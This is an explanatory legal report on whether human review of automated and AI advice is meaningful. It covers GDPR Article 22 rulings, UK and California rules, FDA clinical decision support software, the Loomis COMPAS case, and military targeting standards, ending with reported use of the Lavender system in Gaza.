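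In a parallel case, drivers sued Ola, another ride-hailing company. The district court held that Ola's automatic deductions from drivers' earnings were solely automated decisions. The appeal court also required Ola to explain how it used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles, which affected the drivers' work without formally ending anyone's contract.

The outcome of the Uber case depended heavily on who had the burden of proof. The drivers could not observe how Uber's fraud team worked, so they would probably have lost if they had needed to prove that the team's review was not meaningful.

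### What a person can have explained

The Court of Justice ruled on credit scores again on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet suggested that the customer might not be able to pay. The customer wanted to know how the assessment worked.

The GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in a form they can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. Telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information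 to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

In the benefits case, such an explanation could prompt the claimant to supply a fact that the officer can verify, as with the counterfactual explanations described earlier. The ruling can therefore help the officer check some advice that would otherwise be uncheckable, but only where the data about the person are wrong. If the model gives irregular income too much weight, it will produce the wrong score even from accurate data, and the claimant may have nothing to correct.

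This right applies to automated decisions as defined in Article 22. If the agency convinces a court that its officer was meaningfully involved, the claimant may lose the right to this explanation under the GDPR. She would then have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act, which also covers decisions where a person makes the final decision. Article 86 will apply once the rules on high-risk systems take effect.

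### The UK's replacement articles

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles have been in force since February 5, 2026.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organizations must also consider how much the decision relied on profiling. Article 22B restricts significant automated decisions that use sensitive data. Article 22C requires safeguards, including information about the decision and the chance to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful.

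The UK now allows most solely automated decisions if the organization applies the safeguards. In the EU, an organization that cannot show meaningful human involvement needs one of the three exceptions. UK organizations therefore have less to gain from pretending that a person decided, though they can still avoid applying the safeguards by doing so.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on these articles in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

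- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

Reviewers should meet these criteria for every decision about a person, before the organization applies it. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement in its decisions. The ICO also warns that profiling is often so complex that reviewers find its results difficult to explain or challenge.

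Occasional spot checks are not enough either, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. This limits how much an agency can gain from the audits that a system-level reading of Article 14 of the AI Act would favor, since those audits cover only some claims.

The training criterion addresses reviewers' ability more directly than Article 14 does. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* says the draft emphasises the reviewer's capacity more than before. But an officer who understands a fraud detector's logic and limitations may still be unable to recognise its next mistake.

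In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful human involvement, an automated clocking-in system records that an employee has been late several times, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The manager can check the record against shift rosters or ask the employee whether the clock was broken. A prediction that the employee will be unreliable next year would be much harder to review.

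Human review seems to fall short of these criteria in practice. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO also found that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions for part of the process, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*.

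The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft guidance on May 29, 2026, and does not appear to have published a final version yet. Until it does, the ICO is also keeping the previous guidance available in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

### Presuming automation

In 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor advised presuming that a decision is automated when reviewers rely heavily on recommendations. This presumption would make nominal review easier to challenge, but the advice is not a legal interpretation, so a claimant cannot win a case by citing it.

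It nevertheless fits the GDPR's general principle that organizations must be able to demonstrate their compliance. An agency can produce training records, working times and notes on what officers checked, whereas a claimant usually sees only the final letter. The Amsterdam appeal ruling shows what can happen when an organization cannot account for its review.

The drawback is that agreement rates alone do not reveal heavy reliance, as the discussion of SCHUFA showed. A presumption that the agency can rebut with evidence from the files avoids most of this problem, because only a careful officer can point to the phone call or bank statement that confirmed the fraud.

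### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new wording would set out when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a conditional permission.

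The proposal would also widen the exception for contracts. An organization could argue that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This would make it easier for a bank to abandon human review of loan applications, but would not help a welfare agency, which does not grant benefits by contract.

The Council, which represents the member states, has resisted part of this. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council's later draft of June 22, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), describes Article 22 as a right again but keeps the clarification about contracts. Business groups were dissatisfied, and a June paper from SPCR (2026), a Czech industry confederation, lists the treatment of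 Article 22 among the objections to the Council's text.

The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament can start only once the Parliament has its own position. A joint draft by two parliamentary committees largely keeps an earlier committee draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv reports in *Digital Omnibus* that disagreements within the Parliament's largest group, the EPP, led to a pause in its work.

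EU leaders had called for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026, but this one now looks unlikely to meet that deadline. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original wording. Even if adopted, the proposal would not settle the problem of advisory systems, because the restrictions would still apply only to "solely" automated decisions.

### The welfare officer who cannot check

Whether a decision in the benefits case is solely automated depends on what the officer does and which test a court or regulator applies. The table compares four officers who receive the same fraud flags. The results are only likely, because no court has ruled on these exact facts.

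| The officer | SCHUFA: does the decision draw strongly on the score? | Hamburg: can the officer scrutinize the score? | ICO draft criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each flag within three minutes | Automated | Automated | Automated |
| Investigates each claim and nearly always agrees with the tool | Human, unless the court only counts agreements | Human | Human |
| Cannot check, and refuses a tenth of flags at random | Probably automated | Automated | Doubtful |
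| Knows the tool well and reads every file, but cannot tell which flags are wrong | Automated if the officer follows the score | Probably automated | Probably human |

The last officer is the hardest case. They are conscientious, well trained and free to refuse, so they arguably meet all of the ICO's criteria. But they have no independent grounds for refusing, so it is sensible for them to follow an accurate tool, and the score then determines the outcome. The test under SCHUFA is reliance on the score rather than inability to check it, but that inability tends to lead to reliance.

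If the decision is solely automated, the agency needs a legal basis under Article 22. Consent will rarely work, because a claimant who depends on the money is hardly free to refuse. The realistic option is a national law that authorizes the practice. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a possible purpose of such a law. The Court said in SCHUFA that the law must include measures to correct inaccurate data and minimize errors, and that it cannot override the GDPR's general principles.

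The claimant could then ask for human intervention. A second reviewer who sees only the same file and score will add little. But the claimant can now contribute documents and an account of what happened, which may let the agency verify advice it could not check before.

The right to contest also changes which cases the second reviewer sees. Suppose the tool flags 1,000 claimants, 50 of them wrongly. If 30 of the 50 wrongly flagged claimants and 38 of the 950 correctly flagged ones contest the decision, 44 percent of contested flags are wrong, compared with 5 percent of all flags. To justify overruling the tool in contested cases, the second reviewer needs to be only about 1.3 times as likely to doubt a wrong flag as a correct one, rather than 19 times. The reviewer from the earlier example, who is right 70 percent of the time, should therefore defer to the tool in ordinary cases but act on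 their own judgment in contested ones. They would then clear about 21 of the wrongly flagged claimants who contest and about 11 of the correctly flagged ones.

This benefit depends on innocent people contesting more often than guilty ones. Some of the 20 who didn't contest may have been ill or may never have opened the letter, as happened with the questionnaires in Michigan's MIDAS system. If contesting is easy and carries no risk, more guilty people will also contest. A second reviewer who cannot distinguish wrong flags from correct ones should still defer at an error rate of 44 percent if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If cutting off an innocent household is twice as bad as paying a dishonest one, that reviewer should clear everyone who contests.

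The agency could ask the second reviewer to read the claimant's evidence before seeing the score, and could continue the payments until the review ends. Article 22 does not explicitly require either measure, but a national law that authorizes automated fraud decisions could require both.

### Why the ten-year budget falls outside

Article 22 would not apply to the budget case even if the minister signed the plan without reading it. The article covers decisions about a particular person, normally reached by processing data about that person. The budget system evaluates an economy, and its plan affects people through general laws on taxes and benefits.

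The people affected therefore have no right under Article 22 to human intervention or to contest the plan. SCHUFA doesn't change this, because even if a court found that the minister drew strongly on the forecast, there would be no automated decision about an individual to examine. If the ministry trained its model on citizens' tax records, the GDPR would govern its use of those records, but not the quality of the resulting advice.

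Carrying out the plan would not necessarily bring it within the article either. If parliament cuts a benefit by 5 percent and a computer reduces every payment by that amount, the computer is applying a rule that people have set. In a similar example from the ICO's draft guidance, a business decides which payment cards to accept and software rejects the others. The ICO does not regard the rejection as the software's own decision.

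If the system also selected individual taxpayers for higher assessments or particular claimants for cuts, those selections could be automated decisions under Article 22. The people selected could then challenge them, but they could not use Article 22 to challenge the ten-year plan that made the selections necessary.

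## Rules that depend on whether a person can check the output

Neither Article 14 of the AI Act nor Article 22 of the GDPR explicitly requires that a reviewer be able to tell good advice from bad. US medical device law comes closer, because it exempts some software that advises clinicians, but only if they can independently review the basis of its recommendations. Courts in Luxembourg, Paris and Wisconsin have reached different conclusions about what should happen when people cannot see why a system produced its output.

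### Medical software that a clinician can review

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. In December 2016, Congress exempted some advisory software by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets this exemption. The software must meet four conditions:

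- It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and sensors.
- Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information.
- Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional.
- Its purpose is to let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on the software.

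The last condition concerns the developer's intention, so software can meet it even if a doctor follows every recommendation without checking it. The regulator can therefore apply the test before anyone has used the product, as with the AI Act's classification rules.

The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language which patient data the software uses, how they built and tested the algorithm, and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also show when patient data are missing or unexpected. These recommendations apply to proprietary software too. They are not binding, and a developer may use another way to make independent review possible.

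Two of the agency's examples, a cancer program and a depression program, show that disclosure can determine whether software is regulated. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and give the doctor a ranked list of approved treatments. The cancer program is exempt because it supplies the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program does neither, so it is a regulated device.

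The FDA also holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the independent-review condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. A program that raises an alarm about a possible stroke is therefore a device, even if its developer documents it thoroughly.

Much of what the FDA wants developers to disclose, such as validation results, only helps a doctor judge the software in general. The information about the individual patient is more useful for checking a particular recommendation, since it may show that the software overlooked an allergy.

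The exemption also leaves out some advice that clinicians can check. Software that analyzes a scan is always a device, even if a radiologist can look at the same scan and disagree.

### How the FDA changed its interpretation

The FDA's previous guidance, from September 2022, signaled that the agency would regulate many products that had counted as exempt, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance*. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that some of the 2022 guidance's conditions had no basis in the statute.

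The agency replaced that guidance on January 6, 2026, and issued a minor correction on January 29. Among other changes, the new guidance treats urgency as a factor in whether someone can independently review an output. The 2022 version treated it as a reason the output might not count as a mere recommendation. The new approach makes more sense because a deadline can prevent anyone from checking advice, but it does not turn the advice into an order.

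The other main change concerns software that offers only one option, a design the 2022 guidance treated as a source of automation bias. RAPS reports in *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices* that the FDA has dropped this concern from its definition of the bias. The agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

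A single recommendation with clear reasons can be easier to check than a ranked list of ten. But a list shows the doctor that there are alternatives, and a doctor who sees only one option may not know if the software wrongly ruled out others.

The FDA did not seek public comment on the revision. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes this as unusual for changes of this size. The agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation. Congress wrote the requirement of independent review, but the agency can quite quickly make it stricter or looser in practice.

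### What a regulator can check

Software that fails the independent-review condition remains legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the four conditions determine whether software falls outside the legal definition of a device. For many devices, the developer needs clearance or approval before selling them.

This is a sensible response to uncheckable advice because an agency can examine evidence that no single clinician has. A doctor who sees 20 patients a year with a rare disease is unlikely to notice that a program is wrong about 5 percent of them. A study of 2,000 patients would contain about 100 errors, enough to estimate the error rate and perhaps to discover that most errors involve people over 80.

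The doctor still cannot tell which recommendation is wrong, but has better grounds for trusting the program in general.

Regulatory review also has weaknesses. The agency needs staff who understand the software, and an approval can become outdated when the developer changes the program or hospitals use it on different patients. Developers also spend time and money on review, which gives them a reason to design software that qualifies for the exemption. They may make the advice easier to check, or they may leave out a useful predictor that is hard to explain, which makes the program less accurate.

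### Opaque systems and air passengers

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a system whose matches officials must review individually. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send passengers' booking data to national passenger information units. Computers compare the data with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined" criteria meant to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights group challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

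The system's error rate explains the Court's interest in human review. Biltgen, one of the judges in the case, notes in *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* (2024) that five out of six people whom automated processing identified in 2018 and 2019 were false matches.

At that error rate, 500 of 600 matches would be wrong, so even a mediocre reviewer is valuable. The reviewer from the earlier examples, who is right 70 percent of the time, would clear 350 of the 500 innocent passengers and mistakenly clear 30 of the 100 real suspects. This would be better than no review even if missing a suspect were ten times as bad as passing on an innocent passenger's data.

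The Court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change their assessment criteria, or the weight of those criteria, without human intervention or review. It then added an argument about opacity:

1. Officials must individually review every match by non-automated means.
2. Because AI technology is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program produced a match.
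3. Using such technology could therefore make the individual review redundant.
4. It could also deprive passengers of an effective remedy in court, particularly if they want to show that the results were discriminatory.

The Court thus treated a reviewer's inability to understand the output as a reason to exclude the technology, and did not accept that an official's signature would be enough.

The ruling is still narrower than a ban on opaque AI. It interprets one directive, and its argument about opacity supplements one about the word "pre-determined". A model that developers train once and then freeze does not change its own criteria, so it may fall outside the prohibition on self-learning. But it can be just as opaque as a self-learning one, and the Court's concern about individual review would then apply too.

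The Court of Justice also set requirements for the review. Member states must give reviewers clear, objective criteria for judging a match. After the review, the unit may pass the match on only if it has grounds for a reasonable suspicion. If the reviewer's result differs from the computer's, the authorities must, where applicable, prefer the reviewer's.

This preference works for a system that is usually wrong, but with a highly accurate one it could lead to more mistakes.

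The Court had objected to unexplained warnings long before modern AI. Biltgen describes a 2006 case in which Spain had refused to admit two Algerian men married to Spanish citizens, solely because Germany had entered alerts about them in a shared database. The alerts gave no reasons, so Spanish officials could not check them. The Court held that Spain should have verified that the men posed a genuine and serious threat, and that Germany should have supplied the further information needed to do so.

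### French administrative decisions

France's Constitutional Council considered self-revising algorithms in June 2018. Parliament had passed a law that relaxed restrictions from 1978 and let public authorities make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. A group of senators objected that if an algorithm can rewrite its own rules, the authority cannot know which rules it has applied.

The Conseil constitutionnel, in its *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), upheld the law on the condition that the authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it treated the person concerned. The authority therefore may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

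The law also bars an authority from using an algorithm as the sole basis for a decision if the authority cannot disclose how the algorithm works without violating a legally protected secret. When someone appeals to the authority, it may not rely solely on the algorithm to decide the appeal.

In the EU passenger case, the official who reviews a match needs to understand the match. The French condition applies to the whole authority, so a team of specialists could satisfy it even if the official handling the file knows little about the software. This is more realistic for a large organization, but explaining how a rule produced a result does not establish that the result is correct.

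The condition also leaves a gap for advisory systems, because it applies to decisions based solely on an algorithm. If an officer makes the final decision, the authority can argue that the condition does not apply. A claimant would then have to show that the officer's involvement was only nominal, or rely on the broader meaning of "decision" that the Court of Justice later adopted in SCHUFA.

### A secret risk score at sentencing

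In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a score whose calculation neither they nor the defendant could examine. Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The state believed he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied.

Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe that compares offenders with a group of similar people. The scores put Loomis at high risk of reoffending. The judge ruled out probation, citing this risk, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

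Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because Northpointe's trade secrets prevented him from assessing whether the score was accurate. An expert witness testified that the judge also knew very little about the score, including whether the tool had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument, reasoning that Loomis could check the information that went into the score, which came from public records and his own answers. Such a check would let a defendant correct a false entry about a past conviction, but not find out whether the tool gives past convictions too much weight, because Northpointe kept the weights secret.

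The court did restrict how judges may use the score. They may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the decisive factor in whether the person can safely remain in the community. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, they may still use the score as one factor in deciding whether to divert an offender from prison, whether supervision would be safe, and what its terms should be.

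The court also required written warnings in every report that contains a COMPAS score. They must tell the judge that:

- Northpointe has kept secret how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
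- Northpointe did not develop it for use at sentencing

These warnings can help a judge decide how much to trust the tool in general, but not recognize a wrong score.

The case gives some reason to doubt that warnings change behavior. Loomis's report already included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in choosing the sentence, and the judge mentioned them when rejecting probation. The judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without the scores, which may be true but is hard to verify.

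The requirement of independent factors is stronger than the warnings because it gives an appeal court something to examine. But it also limits what an accurate score can contribute. A score is most valuable, and most likely to decide the outcome, when the other evidence is evenly balanced, yet the ruling forbids judges to let it decide.

The justices wrote warnings about COMPAS without being able to examine it themselves. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of the tool had been a significant problem.

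### California's definition of human involvement

California's definition of human involvement includes the ability to interpret an output. Its privacy agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect on January 1, 2026. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including those about jobs, housing, loans and health care, have until January 1, 2027, to comply with the main duties.

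Under these rules, a human is involved if the person knows how to interpret and use the output, analyzes it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Otherwise, the technology has substantially replaced human decision-making, and the business must inform people before using it, explain its logic on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

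The requirements resemble the criteria in the ICO's draft guidance and have the same weakness, because a loan officer can meet them without being able to tell whether a risk score is right for a particular applicant. Earlier drafts of the regulations also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, which would have included more advisory systems, but the agency removed this category.

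### Exclusion, regulatory review and warning

These laws show three ways to respond when a person cannot check a system's output.

| Response | Example | Who evaluates the system | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude it | Self-learning systems in EU passenger screening | Lawmakers or judges, in general terms | Authorities may not use it for that purpose |
| Send it to a regulator | US software for clinicians | A specialist agency, using evidence from many cases | Developers may sell it if they meet the device rules |
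| Warn the reader | COMPAS scores in Wisconsin | The judge who receives the score | Judges may use it as a supporting factor |

The main objection to excluding opaque tools is that doing so may exclude the most accurate tool. Suppose an opaque tool is wrong 5 percent of the time, and a transparent tool is wrong more often but gives advice that a reviewer can check. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 60 percent of the transparent tool's errors and wrongly rejects 2 percent of its correct recommendations. If the transparent tool is wrong 8 percent of the time, the reviewer's decisions will be about as accurate as the opaque tool's advice. If it is wrong more often than that, people would get more accurate decisions from a reviewer who always follows the opaque tool.

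Checkability matters more if it helps the reviewer catch more errors. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of them could work with a transparent tool that is wrong almost 17 percent of the time and still match the opaque one. Excluding opaque tools therefore makes most sense when explanations substantially improve review, or when nobody knows the opaque tool's error rate.

Besides accuracy, it also matters whether people can challenge what an authority does to them, and the passenger ruling and the French decision both protect that ability. A low average error rate does little for an innocent person who is wrongly singled out and cannot find out why.

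### Applying them to a fraud score

The EU passenger ruling does not apply directly to the benefits case, but a claimant's lawyer could borrow its reasoning. Under that reasoning, the agency would need positive grounds beyond the fraud score to stop a payment. An officer who could neither confirm nor refute the score would have to leave the payments in place.

This would protect honest claimants, but some dishonest claims would still be paid. Suppose the tool flags 1,000 claims, 950 of them correctly, and officers have time to confirm only half of the correct flags. The agency would avoid cutting off the 50 honest households wrongly flagged, but it would keep paying 475 dishonest claims. That is worthwhile only if wrongly cutting off a household is at least 9.5 times as bad as paying a dishonest claim. The agency could reduce the number of dishonest claims it pays by giving officers more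 time or asking claimants for documents.

An approach like the FDA's would treat the same software differently depending on its intended use. Officers can review the basis of each flag if the provider designs the software for people who have an hour and the bank statements, but a regulator would have to examine it if it is meant for officers who have three minutes. Fraud detection suits a regulator's review fairly well, because investigators can thoroughly examine a sample of claims and establish how often the software is wrong.

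The AI Act has no such exemption, but for most systems listed in Annex III it lets providers assess their own compliance. If a regulator tested fraud detectors before agencies used them, the evidence would come from someone who does not profit from selling the detectors.

A warning would be the cheapest option and probably the least effective, unless it named a group about whom the tool is often wrong, such as the self-employed. Someone would have to investigate the tool's errors first to identify such a group.

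### Applying them to a ten-year budget

Excluding uncheckable advice from the budget case would leave the minister with staff whose forecasts are worse. A country that values decisions its citizens can follow and debate might accept worse forecasts. However, the rule would be hard to enforce because a minister can consult an ordinary chatbot without telling anyone.

A weaker version would adopt the French condition and require the ministry to explain the plan in detail to parliament. Members could then discover that the plan depends on an unpopular assumption about immigration, or that it treats one region unfairly. They still could not tell whether the plan's growth forecast is right. If the same system wrote the explanation, they would also be relying on it to reveal the plan's weak points.

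Regulators have little evidence for testing a system's ten-year economic forecasts, because sixty years of data contain only six separate decades. A system that gets 40% of its forecasts wrong would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all six right. If the system was trained on recent text, that text may also describe what happened in the decades used for the test.

Warnings may be more useful to the minister than to the judge or the welfare officer, because a budget allows more than two options. If warned that ten-year revenue forecasts are typically off by 8 percent, the minister can keep a reserve, delay some spending or schedule a review after three years, without knowing whether the forecast is too high or too low. But the typical error has to come from a reliable record of past forecasts, and for ten-year forecasts that record is very short.

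## Meaningful human control and AI advice on targets

The EU AI Act does not cover exclusively military systems, so the limits on a commander in the targeting case must come from other sources. The best-known candidate is the standard of meaningful human control, a mostly political commitment that governments have developed for weapons that attack by themselves. The law of armed conflict applies whatever tools a commander uses, and its duty to verify targets places greater demands on one who receives advice they cannot check.

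### From a campaign demand to a theory of control

In 2013, the British campaign group Article 36 proposed that international law require meaningful human control over every individual attack. In a 2016 briefing for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes gave two premises for the idea. The first is that a machine should not apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, is not in control.

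The premise about the button describes an advisory system with a passive reviewer, so meaningful human control covered such systems from the start, along with machines that fire by themselves. Article 36 had also written in November 2013 that operators need to know why an object has been suggested as a target. A commander who learns that software picked a house because two suspects' phones were there at the same time can ask whether both phones belong to the same family.

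Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the standard a philosophical basis in 2018, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They set two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. If patients in a building are a reason to spare it, the system's output should change when patients move in.
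- **Tracing.** The outcome can be traced to at least one person, in design or in use, who understands what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to check each output. A system that reliably stops recommending a building as a target once patients move in could satisfy the tracking condition even if the commander never learns why its advice changed. This account is therefore more favorable to accurate but uncheckable advice than Article 36's. But someone still has to find out whether the system tracks the right reasons, and that would take many pairs of test cases that differ only in the morally relevant fact, not a single recommendation. Tracing is also in doubt if neither the engineers nor the commander understands both the software and the battlefield.

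### The US standard

The US Department of Defense uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" instead of "meaningful human control". Its Directive 3000.09, from 2012, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise such judgment. A January 2023 revision kept this standard. US officials have explained that the appropriate level varies between weapons and situations, and that people can exercise judgment without manually controlling a weapon, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it.

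Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find potential targets, rank them and bring them to the operator's attention, as long as the operator makes the selection. Such a weapon does not need the senior-level review that the directive requires for many autonomous weapons. It may therefore be exempt from that review even if the operator accepts every suggestion within seconds.

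A program that runs on an intelligence officer's computer and proposes names is not a weapon system, so the directive's standard was not written for it. The military's general rules on targeting still apply to the officer.

### Why advice falls outside rules on autonomous weapons

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two technologies. They divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase. Militaries already use advisory systems in the last three phases, or soon will. Their uses range from drawing up target lists to estimating the damage after a strike.

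Someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to judge beforehand how it will behave, so governments have discussed limits on where, for how long and against which targets it may operate, as well as ways to switch it off. These measures do not help an officer with the different task of deciding whether a name belongs on a target list. AI advice causes harm only if someone believes a wrong output and acts on it, so the officer needs a way to challenge the output.

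Blanchard and Bruun warn that an advisory system can become a de facto autonomous weapon when its operator passively approves its recommendations. A single machine can also be both advisory and autonomous. The US Patriot air defense system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target independently. Some experimental programs connect advisory software to fire-control systems so that the software can automatically point a weapon at a target.

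The difference became a public issue in February 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons. In *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, Villar argues that this refusal wrongly suggests that human authorization is the central safeguard. She distinguishes control, the ability to intervene in time, from judgment, a qualitative assessment of whether a particular attack is lawful. An operator may have control without being able to exercise judgment.

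Villar is concerned about software that generates target profiles, because it selects which features count as relevant and gives the operator a finished target without the context. She does not object to software that only presents gathered information for people to assess. Civilians, for example, lose their protection from attack only while they are directly participating in hostilities, and a profile based on last month's phone calls does not show what a person is doing today.

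The distinction is useful but less sharp than Villar suggests. Software that only displays information can also mislead by leaving something out, and an officer who receives a profile can sometimes open the intelligence behind it. Whether the officer can exercise judgment depends on time and access to the evidence as well as the type of software.

### What governments agreed in Geneva

The main international talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On September 4, 2026, its expert group adopted a report containing elements of a possible future instrument. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, examines the report's definition of these weapons in paragraph 25. The definition covers combinations of weapons and other components that can identify, select and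 engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

An advisory system that has to wait for a commander's approval does not fit this definition, because the definition depends on whether a person intervenes, regardless of whether they have any basis for doing so.

Some advisory software might still be covered because of what it is connected to. Before the adoption, the group's chair stated for the record that the definition depends on a system's capabilities, not its purpose, according to an automatic UN transcript. A Patriot battery in manual mode might therefore count, since it can also fire by itself. Sari points out that components now need only be "operating together" with a weapon, whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. Read literally, this could include an analysis program that supplies targets to an autonomous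 weapon, though the same program would be outside the definition if it supplied them to a commander.

The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets that military personnel have "themselves determined", such as a particular enemy formation, from a category within which the system selects targets itself. A weapon that selects targets within a category remains covered. If a program proposes 200 names and an officer approves the whole list in a minute, it is unclear whether the officer has determined those targets in the chair's sense.

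Several provisions drafted for autonomous weapons would have been valuable for AI advice on targets too. The *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, called on states to provide understandable interfaces and to mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) notes that a July 2026 draft also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

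The chair later told a preparatory meeting that the adopted report includes a requirement for control and human judgment, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

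In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch had urged the treaty's members to adopt a mandate to negotiate a new law. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), they instead reached a compromise on November 21 that gives countries two years to suggest regulations, which could be legally binding or optional. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that they made no firm commitment to rein in lethal autonomous weapons. The new mandate concerns these weapons, so, like the September text, it does not obviously cover advice on targets.

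Another UN process covers military AI in general, including advice. Following a General Assembly resolution, states and other organizations discussed the subject informally in Geneva in June 2026, but they did not negotiate a treaty.

### Reported use in Gaza

The most detailed public account of an advisory targeting system comes from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. In April 2024 it reported on Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to armed groups. Its sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. According to the report, as summarized in Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), officers spent around 20 seconds reviewing each person before a strike, in many cases only confirming that the target was male. One officer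 said he added no value beyond serving as a rubber stamp.

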